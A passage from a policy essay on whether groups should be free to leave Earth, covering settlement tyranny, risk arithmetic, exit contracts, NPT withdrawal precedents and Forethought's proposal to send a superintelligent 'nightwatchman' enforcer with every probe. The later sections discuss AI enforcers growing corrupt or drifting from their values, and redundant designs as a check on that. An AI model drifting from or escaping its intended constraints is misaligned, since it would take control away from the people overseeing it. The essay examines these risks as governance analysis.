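One of MacAskill's proposals hedges against lock-in without requiring anyone to leave. New global institutions would expire after a fixed period, perhaps 20 years, unless their members renewed them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution to lapse after 19 years. Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, began with interim agreements. Its members started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and these took effect four years later. MacAskill thinks the temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States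 to join.

An expiry date would help against a regime that was slowly getting worse but still followed its own rules. It wouldn't stop rulers who ignored the date. It would also add a new danger, because the ban on the pathogen would lapse with everything else if the members failed to agree on renewal. MacAskill suggests delaying widespread settlement of space as well, so that nobody can seize its resources before the world has decided how to share them. That may be wise, but it conflicts with using settlements as a hedge, because the hedge works best if they start early.

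### What it takes to keep everyone on Earth

A regime that forbids departure has to stop people who try to leave anyway. It would need to watch everyone who builds large rockets, and to disable or destroy ships that launch without permission. Ćirković objected to Torres that suppressing differences would mean repression on Earth. A ban on leaving would add the policing of departures to that repression.

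Few governments could enforce such a ban. On a Forethought podcast, guests Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss whether the United States could use its lead in rocketry to lock its rivals out of space. They think SpaceX's Starship rocket could give the country around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity. They also discuss the interceptors that the United States plans to put in orbit as part of Golden Dome, its missile defence system. Interceptors that could stop a settlers' ship could probably stop another country's satellites and missiles too. Whoever controlled them would have a military advantage over every other state, which would help anyone trying to rule the world.

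The regime would need guards unless it let every group leave, because to refuse even one dangerous applicant, it must be able to stop that applicant's ship. But a regime that approved most applications would face fewer escape attempts and could probably manage with a smaller force.

### Whether the settlers would be free

Leaving Earth might not make anyone freer. The astrobiologist Charles Cockell predicted in *An essay on extraterrestrial liberty* (2008) that settling space would produce some of the most appalling tyrannies people can devise. A mistake with an airlock on Mars could kill everyone nearby, so a settlement would need stricter safety rules than any society has had. Settlers would also depend on each other for air, as people on Earth do not, which would give them many ways to control each other. Cockell thought that laws to protect freedom would have to be so extensive that they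 might themselves become a kind of despotism. In *Essay on the Causes and Consequences of Extraterrestrial Tyranny* (2010), he added that vast distances would encourage isolation, and that liberty on Earth might depend on liberty in space.

Robert Zubrin, who campaigns for the settlement of Mars, has replied that people won't freely move to a tyranny. *Brightening the Skies* (Crawford, 2022) reports the exchange, including Cockell's answer that totalitarian governments on Earth might found settlements of their own. Interviewed for Space Settlement Progress' *Freedom Engineering in Space*, Cockell accepted that an openly tyrannical settlement might struggle to find recruits. But he pointed out that once people have arrived, they are physically isolated under whoever governs them, and their children won't have chosen to come.

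People who used the right of exit to reach Mars would therefore find that right weakest there. Kukathas (2013), in *Exit, freedom and gender*, observes that the scope of such a right depends partly on the society a person wants to enter. Someone who wanted to leave a Martian settlement would need a spacecraft and another settlement willing to take in a stranger. If Mars had only one town, the ten thousand settlers would have built a society harder to leave than almost any country on Earth.

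Cockell has since put more emphasis on prevention. In *Charles S. Cockell's "Interplanetary Liberty"*, a short piece about his book, Cockell (2022) still expects strong central power in any settlement, and even thinks it beneficial, because anarchy would be disastrous where the environment kills instantly. But he denies that tyranny is inevitable, and wants designers to assume that somebody will attempt it. In the interview he recommends several oxygen plants instead of one, competing companies to run them, and more than one firm able to fly people out. Residents chosen by lot could attend meetings about the oxygen supply and write public reports. All this costs money, though engineers would want much of the duplication anyway in case something broke, and a determined despot with enough support could still overcome these safeguards.

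Cockell suggests minimising the cameras and microphones inside a habitat, even those that monitor its structure. Inspectors enforcing a safety regime would want more of them, since cameras in a laboratory might be their only way to learn what the settlers were making. The settlement that best protected its inhabitants' freedom would therefore be among the hardest to inspect.

If settlements often became tyrannies, letting groups leave would be a poorer hedge, because a settlement that had locked in its own bad values would preserve very little of value. Many separate tyrannies might still be better than one. Those within the solar system would be rivals, so each would face Caplan's dilemma, and some would probably reform or collapse. But tyrannies around different stars would have so little contact that each could last as long as a world government without rivals.

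### Whether rivals would make Earth less free

Deudney fears that settlements would also endanger liberty on Earth. Crawford traces the argument to the eighth of the *Federalist Papers*, in which Alexander Hamilton defended the proposed American constitution. Hamilton warned that nations under continual threat of attack eventually "become willing to run the risk of being less free". A world government with nobody outside it would need police but hardly an army. If independent settlements existed, it would have possible enemies, and its leaders could cite the threat to justify secrecy, emergency powers and the arrest of critics.

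Crawford replies that a world government would have to concentrate some power anyway to deal with dangers on Earth, so the risk of tyranny exists whether or not anyone leaves. That is certainly true of a regime with inspectors in every laboratory. But settlements could still increase the risk, because preparing for war with another planet takes much more power than inspecting laboratories, and a government can more easily justify silencing people by pointing to a human enemy than to a pathogen. To reduce the risk, Crawford proposes a federation that includes the settlements from the beginning, so it would not be a case of groups leaving.

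Caplan and Deudney could both be right about rivals, though they seem to disagree. Rivals might make a dictatorship on Earth more likely to arise but less likely to last. That would be a bad tradeoff for the people who have to live under it. Someone worried mainly about lock-in might accept it, because a tyranny that falls after 70 years leaves the rest of the future open. But the tradeoff is only worthwhile if the rivalry doesn't end in a war that kills everyone.

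Competition between rivals can also lock in a future that almost no one would have chosen. Assadi calls a future shaped by competition in this way an "evolutionary future" and gives the spread of farming as a historical example. Early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but their land could feed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, although nobody had chosen this for humanity. Assadi argues that if technology one day stops improving, whatever practices are winning by then could stay dominant indefinitely.

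Assadi thinks that a world government, strong coordination between states or a strong advantage for defenders could each prevent such a future. Letting groups leave the regime rules out a world government and makes strong coordination much harder. Defenders may well have the advantage between stars, where a community could ignore its competitors and live as it liked, but they would be more exposed on Mars.

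### How much risk the hedge is worth

A simple calculation shows how dangerous exit would have to be before it stopped being worthwhile as a hedge. Let a good future be worth 1, and let both extinction and a permanent bad order be worth 0. Three numbers then matter:

- *L* is the chance that the order on Earth becomes worthless and permanent.
- *s* is the share of a good future's value that exit would save if that happened.
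- *r* is the added chance that exit ruins everything, for settlers and everyone else.

If nobody leaves, the expected value of the future is 1 − *L*. If groups leave, it is (1 − *r*)(1 − *L* + *Ls*), because they save *s* when Earth goes wrong, but only if they haven't already destroyed everything. Exit is therefore the better choice when

*r* < *Ls* ÷ (1 − *L* + *Ls*)

If *L* is 20 per cent and *s* is 10 per cent, the highest acceptable *r* is 0.02 ÷ 0.82, or about 2.4 per cent. The table gives the results for other guesses.

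| Chance of a worthless order on Earth (*L*) | If exit would save 10% of the value | If exit would save 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 2.4% | 11% |
| 50% | 9.1% | 33% |

At the official's earlier figure of one in a million per century, the risk from one departure over 100 centuries is below every limit in the table. The 9.5 per cent risk from a thousand departures is acceptable in only two of the eight cases, both of which assume that exit saves half of the value.

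Even in those two cases, a thousand departures would probably be far too many. Suppose *L* is 20 per cent, each settlement has an even chance of staying free, and a single free settlement would save half of the value. One departure then saves 25 per cent on average, and ten save 49.95 per cent. The other 990 could save almost nothing more, but they would account for nearly all the danger. The expected value of the future rises from 0.80 with no departures to 0.90 with ten, then falls to 0.81 with a thousand. Ten is the best number in this example, but someone who compared a thousand departures only with none would approve them all because 0.81 is still higher than 0.80.

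If Deudney is right, exit also raises *L*. With *s* at 10 per cent, exit stops being worthwhile once it raises *L* from 20 per cent to more than 22.2 per cent, even if no settlement ever harms anyone. With *s* at 50 per cent, exit remains worthwhile until *L* doubles to 40 per cent. So the possibility that rivals lead to tyranny is a serious objection to exit if settlements would save little, but it weakens considerably as the amount they would save increases.

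The calculation also assumes that no future is worse than nothing. If a permanent order that tortured its subjects were worth −1 instead of 0, the highest acceptable *r* in the first example would rise from 2.4 to 3.2 per cent. But a departed group could create such a future too, by filling a star system with digital minds in agony. If the ruin caused by exit were worth −1, and a bad order on Earth were still worth 0, the limit would fall to 1.1 per cent. If the ruin were worth −10, it would fall to less than 0.2 per cent. People who give great weight to suffering could therefore support or oppose letting groups leave, depending on where they thought suffering was more likely.

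The calculation also leaves out rights. Someone who agrees with Nozick would not think that the ten thousand lost their claim to leave because an official had changed an estimate of *r* from 2 per cent to 3. People on Earth have a right not to be killed, and they could object to a risk to their lives even if taking that risk improved the future on average. All three numbers are also guesses, and the regime's officials have a motive to underestimate *L*, so someone the regime doesn't employ should probably estimate it.

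## Letting groups leave on written conditions

An official can offer the ten thousand a contract that lets them go to Mars and govern themselves if they accept certain limits and let somebody check that they keep to them. This arrangement, called conditional exit, avoids both confining them and letting them take whatever they like. Whether it protects anyone depends on what the settlers do decades after signing, when they may need nothing from the people who wrote the terms.

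### What the contract could contain

The regime could ask a settlement on Mars for seven things.

| Term | What it prevents | How a breach would show | Who could respond in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of forbidden technologies | Building the pathogen, weapons or banned AI | Only to someone inside the laboratory | Inspectors living in the town |
| Inspection | Secret work | A locked door or a late answer | Ships already near Mars |
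| Limits on cargo | Arriving with forbidden equipment | A search at the launch site | The regime, before launch |
| Limits on industry | Outgrowing Earth | Heat and launches that telescopes can see | Earth, over several years |
| Ban on further departures | New groups that never signed | A launch | Ships already near Mars |
| Bond held on Earth | Breaches that cost the settlers nothing | Only through other terms | A court or bank on Earth, within days |
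| Dependence on supplies | Breaches by a town that can't live alone | Only through other terms | Earth, by holding back the next shipment |

A list of forbidden technologies leaves the settlers free in everything else, but it is hard to write. The machine that makes their medicine can also make a pathogen, so the list would have to forbid a use of the machine, which nobody can see from orbit. Lists also go out of date. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI. Any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to stay in a monitored building. The paper also cites an estimate that the computing needed to train an AI of a given ability falls threefold every year.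 At that rate, a limit of 16 chips would have to drop below one within three years. The draft therefore bans the research that causes the fall and lets a technical body revise the definitions. Settlers who had signed a fixed list would have to accept each revision after they had left.

The same draft details an inspection system adapted from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Any member can request an inspection of a suspicious site. If the treaty's Executive Council agrees unanimously, the host country has 24 hours to admit the inspectors, and in the meantime other members may watch the site and search anyone who leaves. No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. On Mars, a 24-hour deadline makes sense only if the inspectors already live there. They would share the settlers' air and perhaps marry into their families, which might make them slow to report a neighbour. One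 friendly Council member could also protect the settlement by voting against an inspection.

Telescopes and satellites can replace inspectors only for large projects. The authors expect satellites to spot data centres on Earth with more than 10,000 H100s by their electrical substations and waste heat. At 700 watts each, 10,000 H100s use 7 megawatts. A Martian town of ten thousand people that grew its food under lamps would use far more power, and much of the town would probably be underground for protection from radiation. A cluster of 16 chips uses about 11 kilowatts, which the lamps of one modest greenhouse could hide.

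The regime can check cargo far more easily, because it searches the ship while it still fully controls whether the ship leaves. That protection wears off as the settlers learn to build what they couldn't bring. They can also receive designs by radio.

A limit on industry would do the most to prevent a return threat. In the earlier example, a fast-growing settlement overtook Earth in 51 years. If its industry could grow only at Earth's rate of 3 per cent a year, it would never catch up. But the settlers would probably resent this limit more than any other, because a poor town in a deadly environment becomes safer by making more spare parts, and the contract would keep it poor.

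A ban on further departures addresses the risk that the terms will be lost as later groups split off. Suppose each settlement has a 95 per cent chance of passing the terms on intact to the next one in a chain. The terms would then have about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten foundings and about an 8 per cent chance of surviving fifty. A ban would prevent this loss, but the founders would be denying their grandchildren the right to leave, which they had used themselves.

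The last two terms give the settlers something to lose. Scher and colleagues suggest similar measures for AI chips. The United States and China could each install switches that shut down the other's chips, the chips could stop working unless several countries kept renewing a licence, or important facilities could be located in third countries that could seize them. On Mars, the settlers might depend on a DNA synthesiser that needs a new licence from Earth every month. The licence would constrain them only until they built their own synthesiser. Until then, any government on Earth, including a tyrannical one, could cut off their medicine.

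### Why the terms weaken after departure

The settlers have the most reason to accept terms before they leave, when they need permission, a ship and years of supplies. They may sign sincerely, but once they can make their own air, food and machinery, they will have much less reason to comply, and by then many of their leaders will be people who never agreed to the terms.

A bond becomes a weaker deterrent in the same way. Suppose the settlers leave a deposit on Earth worth a full year of their output, and it earns 3 per cent interest. If their economy grows at 30 per cent a year, as in the earlier example, the deposit is worth about 36 days of output after ten years and less than four days after twenty. Even at 10 per cent growth, it is worth about 98 days after twenty years. The regime could require the settlers to keep adding to the deposit, but a settlement thinking of breaking the contract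 would stop paying first.

Dependence on supplies lasts longer if the settlers still have to import something vital, such as computer chips. But Earth and Mars line up for an efficient flight only about every 26 months, so any sensible town would keep more than two years of stock, and an embargo would take that long to hurt. The regime would also have to be willing to let ten thousand people die, many of them children, because a few officials had built something forbidden. The settlers might reasonably bet that it wouldn't. It could more believably threaten to withhold things that people want but can live without, such as new drug designs, though that threat would give it less power over the settlers.

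Distance makes all of this worse. Let *b* be the time between a decision to break the terms and having the forbidden thing, which arms control experts call the breakout time. Let *n* be the time until somebody notices, *s* the signal delay, and *r* the time a response takes to arrive. Earth can stop the breach only if

*n* + *s* + *r* < *b*

If somebody notices a violation at once, police could arrive about three days after it happens on the Moon. For Mars, the delay can reach 33 months, made up of a 26-month wait for the planets to line up and a seven-month flight. For the nearest star, it is about 46 years, even with ships that travel at a tenth of the speed of light. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far took around four months. At that pace, a settlement on Mars could finish several before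 police arrived, but a settlement on the Moon could not finish one.

The regime can shorten *r* by keeping ships and officers at Mars, but their number would have to grow with the settlement, and an independent town would see them as an occupying army. Even this is impractical between stars. Regular supply ships would have stopped long before, so the regime could not threaten an embargo, and it would have no enforcer there unless it sent a machine along with the settlers.

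The regime should therefore rely most on terms that the settlers carry out before they leave. Anything they promise to do later needs a reason that will still matter to them then.

### What happened when North Korea left

States face the same temptation once they have collected a treaty's benefits and no longer need them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, forbids all but five of its members to acquire nuclear weapons and promises those it forbids access to civilian nuclear technology. Article X of the official text, UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, lets a member withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The member must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and state what the events were.

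Nielsen and Simpson (2004) trace this clause to an earlier treaty that banned most nuclear tests, and note that the NPT's drafters added conditions to it. Bunn and Rhinelander (2005), in *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT*, argue that the right to leave is conditional. But the NPT's text lets the departing state decide whether the events were extraordinary.

North Korea is the only member to have used the clause. Finke recounts that it gave notice in 1993 but changed its mind before the notice ran out. It withdrew in 2003, citing American hostility and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects members' civilian nuclear sites. According to the Vienna Group of Ten's *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024), North Korea tested nuclear weapons in 2006, 2009 and 2013, twice in 2016 and once in 2017. The Security Council imposed sanctions after the first test, but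 Scher and colleagues observe that these did not stop the programme.

Lawyers still disagree about whether North Korea has left the treaty. The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*, written during the treaty's review conference in May 2026, reports that other members don't accept the withdrawal as legally valid. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) counts North Korea among the 191 parties and calls its withdrawal "legally contested". The dispute has had no visible effect on North Korea's weapons. A settlement could likewise keep its legal status in dispute for centuries while building whatever it wanted.

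The NPT's record is better than this one case suggests. About 190 members over 56 years add up to fewer than 11,000 years of membership, and only one member has left. That is roughly a 1 per cent chance per member per century, although one event is very weak evidence for a rate. At that rate, as with the hundred colonies discussed earlier, at least one departure in a century would be more likely than not. The world has so far survived North Korea's bombs, so this failure rate may be tolerable for nuclear weapons, but it would not be tolerable for something that a single group could use to kill everyone.

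Counting withdrawals also misses members who stay and cheat. No state has withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention, but Finke notes that Boris Yeltsin, as Russia's president, admitted a violation of it. A state that wants to cheat can gain more by staying than by leaving, because giving formal notice would draw everyone's attention to it.

Several governments want departing states to give back what they gained as members. The Vienna Group, which has eleven members, recommends that nuclear material, equipment and technology acquired under the treaty remain under inspection after a state withdraws. It also wants suppliers' contracts to require a departing state to dismantle or return what it bought. In *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference* (2026), the twelve states of the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative propose extending the suppliers' claim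 to any bomb material made with their equipment.

That conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Suppliers can still put return clauses in their own contracts, but someone has to enforce them. A state that has just built a bomb is unlikely to return its reactor, and it cannot return what its engineers have learned. On Mars the problem would be worse, since the settlers would need the disputed machines to stay alive.

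### Leaving the treaty without leaving the ban

Scher and colleagues tried to write a stricter withdrawal clause. They summarise their treaty in the 2026 conference proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI and give the full text in an appendix. Article XV lets a state withdraw over the same kind of extraordinary events as the NPT, but with 12 months' notice. During those months, the state must hand over or permanently disable its large clusters of AI chips and its chip-making equipment, until other members can certify that it is unable to build dangerous AI. If it later tries to build superintelligence anyway, the other members may sabotage, seize or bomb the project as a last resort. Scher and colleagues write that these conditions go beyond anything they could readily find in earlier treaties.

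A state could therefore leave the treaty and still be subject to the ban. It would lose its chips and remain under threat of attack, so it would not have exited in the sense used here, at least as far as AI is concerned. Article XV also sets the right timing, because it requires the departing state to disarm while the others still have inspectors in the country.

Exit conditions depend on the remaining members being willing and able to use force. The threat of force may be enough to make a small state hand over its chips, but if the United States or China left, the rest of the world would be threatening a nuclear power with air strikes. The authors acknowledge that a state that keeps its existing chips might break out quickly, and that a breakout might take a decade or more if everyone scrapped their chips and the factories that make them. They still preferred to let people keep using existing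 AI.

The notice period would not suit Mars either, since 12 months can pass without a good launch date. Finke recommends only four months for a similar AI treaty, to match the fastest construction time for a large data centre. If a country outside the treaty started building one, members would have time to withdraw and stay ahead. By the same method, notice on Mars should last about three years, so that inspectors could get there before it ended. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. A regime that covered all of humanity would have no outsiders, so by Finke's argument it would have little reason to offer anyone a right to withdraw.

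### Capping what each civilisation may own

In 2026 Jordan Stone suggested limiting the resources a civilisation may own, because a regime could not search cargo or post inspectors around other stars, and vast resources are much harder to hide. Some of the dangers that could destroy a galaxy might take enormous resources to trigger. Stone would work out the smallest amount that could trigger any of these, which might be one star or a million, and forbid any civilisation to own that much. An enforcer with more resources than anyone else could defeat a civilisation that exceeded the limit, or neighbours could agree to act against it together. They would have a selfish reason to do so, because a civilisation that large might also dominate them.

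A cap would be easier to check than a list of forbidden technologies. A civilisation that captured most of a star's light would make the star look dimmer, and astronomers many light years away could notice.

Stone recognises that civilisations could pool their resources. If triggering a danger took the output of 100 stars and each civilisation could own one star, a hundred civilisations could trigger it together. To prevent this, the enforcer would have to supervise joint projects and monitor communications, which Stone finds hard to reconcile with free will. A single civilisation could also store its star's output for a century and have as much energy as 100 stars produce in a year, so the cap would have to cover stored energy as well as stars.

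Other dangers take few resources to start. Stone's examples are self-replicating probes and ideas so contagious and harmful that they bring down whole societies. Damon Binder describes two ways to trigger vacuum decay, and a cap would block only one of them. It would rule out making tiny black holes, which takes an enormous accelerator, but not triggering decay through the Higgs field, which takes hardly any energy.

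The enforcer is also a danger. To defeat an alliance of offenders, it would probably need enough resources to trigger the catastrophe itself. Stone worries that it might become corrupt, drift from its original values or cause the disaster it was guarding against. It would also have to spread its forces widely enough to react quickly while keeping them strong enough to win. Relying on neighbours avoids creating one supreme power, but a few civilisations could defeat the arrangement if they decided the limit was foolish and combined their resources. Stone expects this to happen often among billions of civilisations.

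A cap might still be worth having against dangers that need the output of many stars, if there were few enough civilisations to watch. It would not affect the ten thousand, who would own a small part of one planet.

### A contract that restrains Earth

All these terms restrain the people who leave. In 2016 the astrobiologist Jacob Haqq-Misra proposed making Mars independent from the start, on terms that mainly restrain those who stay on Earth. Settlers would give up their citizenship on Earth for citizenship of Mars, and could not represent any group on Earth or acquire wealth there. Governments, companies and individuals on Earth could not trade with Mars, interfere in its development, own land there or demand its resources. Anything the settlers brought would belong to Mars permanently. People on the two planets could share information only for science and education. Haqq-Misra hopes that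 people who begin again, free from Earth's influence, will develop new values that people on Earth could also learn from.

The plan would take away most of a safety regime's influence over the settlers, because they would have no wealth on Earth to post as a bond and no trade to embargo. Sending an inspector with the power to close a laboratory would count as interference. The plan also conflicts with the Outer Space Treaty, which requires governments to supervise their nationals in space. Its ban on trade would help in one respect, because a leaked pathogen would have almost no way to reach Earth without cargo from Mars.

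Haqq-Misra's approach does address the settlers' reason to fear Earth, which the other terms neglect. Iran shows what can happen when a weaker party accepts inspection and doesn't feel protected by it. The Arms Control Association reports that Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites under IAEA safeguards in 2025 and 2026, although it also says there are undeniable concerns about Iran's programme and its stock of enriched uranium. Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026) reports that an Iranian member of parliament proposed leaving the NPT in September 2026, arguing that after these attacks membership brought the country nothing but harm. Another member replied that Iran should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon, because announcing its withdrawal earlier would hurt the country. RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов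 о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026) reports that by late November parliament had several withdrawal bills ready and was waiting for the leadership to decide.

A better contract would restrain both sides. Earth could inspect for a short list of forbidden things and promise to leave everything else alone. Scher and colleagues include similar limits in their draft. Under it, a state that attacks an AI project must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and may not use the attack to seize territory, extract resources or change a government. The settlers would fear inspectors less if they believed such promises.

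Earth can break its promises without much risk while the settlement is small, and the settlers can break theirs once it is strong. In between, there may be some decades when each side could hurt the other enough to make both keep the contract. That would be a good time to renegotiate it.

### Signs that the terms are failing

None of these signs proves that a settlement has broken its contract. A town that stores extra medicine may only be careful. But if several appear together, the regime should act while it still has ships close enough to matter:

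- Inspectors have to wait longer for access, or the settlers start to object to particular inspectors.
- The town uses much more power than its declared population and industry need.
- Specialists in a forbidden field stop publishing or change jobs without explanation. Scher and colleagues would monitor the employment of former AI researchers to catch this.
- The settlers begin making the last few things they used to import, or store far more than they need until the next ship.
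- The bond is worth only a few days of output, and the settlement refuses to add to it.
- Politicians prepare the legal case for leaving, or discuss what the settlement should build before it announces anything.
- A new group leaves the settlement without signing the terms.
- The people who check compliance lose their mandate. This happened to the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, after fourteen years of unanimous support.
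- Earth breaks its own promises, by delaying supplies it owes or attacking a site that its inspectors had approved.

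## Sending an automated enforcer with the settlers

Contract terms are of little use around another star if nobody is near enough to enforce them. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligence that enforces a few prohibitions and lets the settlers govern themselves in everything else. The name comes from the night-watchman state, a phrase Robert Nozick popularised for a government that only protects people from violence, theft and breach of contract.

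### Why punishment comes too late

On Earth, police mostly deter crime by catching offenders afterwards. Forethought asks how that would work if somebody conquered an inhabited galaxy. The neighbouring galaxies might need millions of years to hear about it and prepare a response, and each would rather strengthen its own defences than spend resources on a war for strangers. Punishment would also be impossible if the crime were triggering vacuum decay, because nobody would survive to carry it out.

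In a footnote, Forethought relays Kevin Kohler's observation that past empires held together with delays of up to about three months, the time a ship took from England to Australia in the 19th century. Light travels a quarter of a light year in three months, so an empire that tolerated the same delay could govern the whole solar system but not the nearest star, which is 17 times farther away than that. Even Mars is harder to govern than this suggests, because soldiers could travel to Australia on the same ship as the news but would reach Mars long after a radio message.

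Forethought concludes that between stars, enforcement has to be local and has to stop the crime before it happens.

### What the enforcer would do

If the ten thousand choose the nearest star instead of Mars, the regime lets their ship go only with a nightwatchman on board. After they arrive, the nightwatchman has to stay strong enough to defeat everyone else in the star system. It therefore watches their industry grow and inspects any new superintelligence they build to make sure it shares the nightwatchman's aims or cannot interfere with them. It also audits how they use computers and other resources. Its code forbids them to seize other people's property, do anything that could destroy the universe, or create suffering on an astronomical scale. It may also forbid wasteful races for new stars.

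If the settlers' grandchildren want to move on to another star, their probe must carry a copy of the nightwatchman. This would largely solve the problem of terms getting lost as new groups split off. To have a 99 per cent chance of surviving fifty foundings, terms would need to survive each one 99.98 per cent of the time. That would be hard for a political tradition, but it is easy for software, because a computer can compare the copy with the original bit by bit.

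Forethought accepts that some craft could safely leave without a nightwatchman, such as very slow probes or probes that cannot replicate themselves. But nobody yet knows how capable a probe must be before it becomes dangerous, and settlers with a head start might outrun or overpower a nightwatchman sent after them. Forethought would therefore consider delaying departures until technology is close to its limits and people know what the nightwatchmen must guard against, though the ten thousand could die long before then.

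The nightwatchman could also enforce contracts. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth agrees to run computers full of blissful minds if Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, runs copies of Earl. Neither can check on the other from outside, and if Andy cheated, Earl would keep his own promise for about two million years before finding out. With a nightwatchman at each end, they could trust the deal. Forethought also tentatively suggests that nightwatchmen could collect taxes to pay for things like scientific research and defence against aliens, in which case people could not escape taxation by leaving Earth.

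Legitimate authorities could update the code, for instance after a vote of everyone it binds. If the farthest settlement were 1,000 light years from Earth, sending out the proposal, collecting the votes and announcing the result would each take 1,000 years. A warning about a newly discovered way to destroy the universe would travel at the speed of light, but vacuum decay would spread almost as fast, so the warning would help only if the discoverer did not use the discovery. Forethought expects scientists to identify nearly all such dangers before anyone leaves the solar system, in which case the nightwatchmen would not need these warnings.

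### Where the idea came from

Forethought took the idea from a supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to hold back superintelligence until 2040, and afterwards people begin to divide up the universe. The supplement suggests in passing that every probe could carry a nightwatchman to stop colonies from seizing others' resources. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team kept this material out of the main text because policymakers in Washington might find auctions of galaxies too weird.

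Others had reached similar ideas separately. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a superintelligence that would keep the peace on Earth by stopping invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the building of rival superintelligences. Its author later learned that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had been considering almost the same plan, under almost the same name, in 2022. Avi Parrack, a guest on the Forethought podcast about American rocketry, wrote in a forum comment that he had long opposed strong space governance because he feared tyranny. He began to change his mind partly because he no longer thought an advantage for defenders would be enough to prevent catastrophe.

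Nightwatchmen would meet some of Jordan Stone's demands on an enforcer more easily than a central fleet would. Each only has to be stronger than the settlers in its own system, and it is already there when they start a forbidden project. If a hundred civilisations tried to pool their resources for such a project, each one's nightwatchman could stop that civilisation's contribution. But nightwatchmen could still become corrupt, and every inhabited system would contain one that was already stronger than the settlers there.

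### Who would choose the code

According to Forethought, the supplement discusses markets and democratic votes as ways to decide which acts are harmful enough to forbid. Alexander adds that in the scenario, superintelligences first solve whatever philosophical problems can be solved, then help human governments plan the future. Forethought leaves open who should vote and how, but wants careful reflection before any version of the code is made final.

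Wealth could strongly influence the result. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that the scenario gives people claims to distant resources and lets them sell these to the rich. It compares this with Russia after the Soviet Union, where ordinary people received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and a few owners took control within a decade. The supplement considers some remedies, including a waiting period before anyone may sell and releasing only 10 per cent of resources at first, another 10 per cent after a century and another after a millennium. The critic thinks the inequality would affect more than luxury, because someone with a thousand galaxies could keep a mind running about a thousand times as long as someone with one.

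This matters for the nightwatchman because its code protects property. If a few people bought most of the galaxies early on, every nightwatchman would defend their ownership for as long as it ran. If a market also chose the code, the same people might have the most say in what it forbade. Forethought describes the code as narrow, but a rule about property is much broader than a rule against vacuum decay, since it determines who may live where. The ten thousand could go to the nearest star only if they owned it or had the owner's permission.

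A vote would also have problems if voters could copy themselves. A commenter on the same essay expects people to undermine any later round of distribution by cloning themselves or secretly raising descendants who share all their aims. The author suggests counting all of one person's clones as a single entity, which would work until the clones began to disagree.

### What happens if the code is wrong

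Forethought admits that sending out nightwatchmen would be a form of lock-in. A code that forbids too much and is hard to change could stop moral progress. Dangerous people will find a way around a code that forbids too little, or rewrite one that is easy to change. But it says the alternatives might lock in far more, such as filling the universe with identical blissful minds or letting a very wise AI make every important decision. Forethought thinks the nightwatchman may be close to the least lock-in that can prevent catastrophe.

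That is a good reply to people who prefer those alternatives, but it doesn't show that all three prohibitions need an unbeatable enforcer. A nightwatchman that guarded only against vacuum decay would lock in much less, and the authorities could make its one rule very hard to change. The rules on property could then expire after a time, like the global institutions William MacAskill proposes.

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* expresses optimism that rival powers could agree on a code, because the American states agreed on a constitution despite their quarrel over the slave trade. But that agreement left slavery in place, and abolishing it took a civil war and an amendment. A night-watchman installed in 1789 to keep the peace and protect property would have prevented the war and returned runaway slaves to their owners.

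The same author wants the major powers to be able to amend the nightwatchman's duties, or retire it, by consensus. The rules for doing so should not name any country, because today's powers may not matter in a century. This avoids locking in today's powers, but the consensus requirement still gives every major power a veto. A commenter points out that war as a last resort shapes how states bargain today, so a lot would depend on what replaced it. If the existing code simply continues when the powers disagree, a power that benefits from a bad rule can refuse to change it and lose nothing.

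### One flaw in every copy

If all the nightwatchmen were identical, one mistake could affect every settled star, and nobody would be strong enough to correct it by force. Forethought considers using different designs that enforce the same code, but notes that more designs make it more likely that at least one is faulty. A single faulty nightwatchman might let its star system destroy everyone.

How bad this trade-off is depends on the kind of mistake. A nightwatchman could miss something forbidden or block something harmless. Suppose each design has a 1 per cent chance of each kind of flaw, independently of the others. To be cautious, suppose also that two designs with the same kind of flaw always make the same mistake.

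| Arrangement | Some system lacks protection | Settlers are wrongly blocked everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| One design for all systems | 1% | 1% |
| Ten designs, one in each system | 9.6% | practically zero |
| Three designs in every system, any of which can stop an act | 0.0001% | 3% |
| Three designs in every system, two of which must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Using ten designs protects people from a tyranny that covers every star, but makes it almost ten times as likely that someone can trigger vacuum decay. Putting three designs on each probe and letting the majority decide makes both outcomes less likely than a single design does. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suggests a similar arrangement, in which one system decides what to do, another checks that the decision is within its powers, and a third carries it out.

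These figures hold only if the flaws are independent. If one company built all three designs, or the same superintelligence helped with each, the designs might share a mistake. All three would also enforce a badly written rule, because their designers wanted faithful enforcement.
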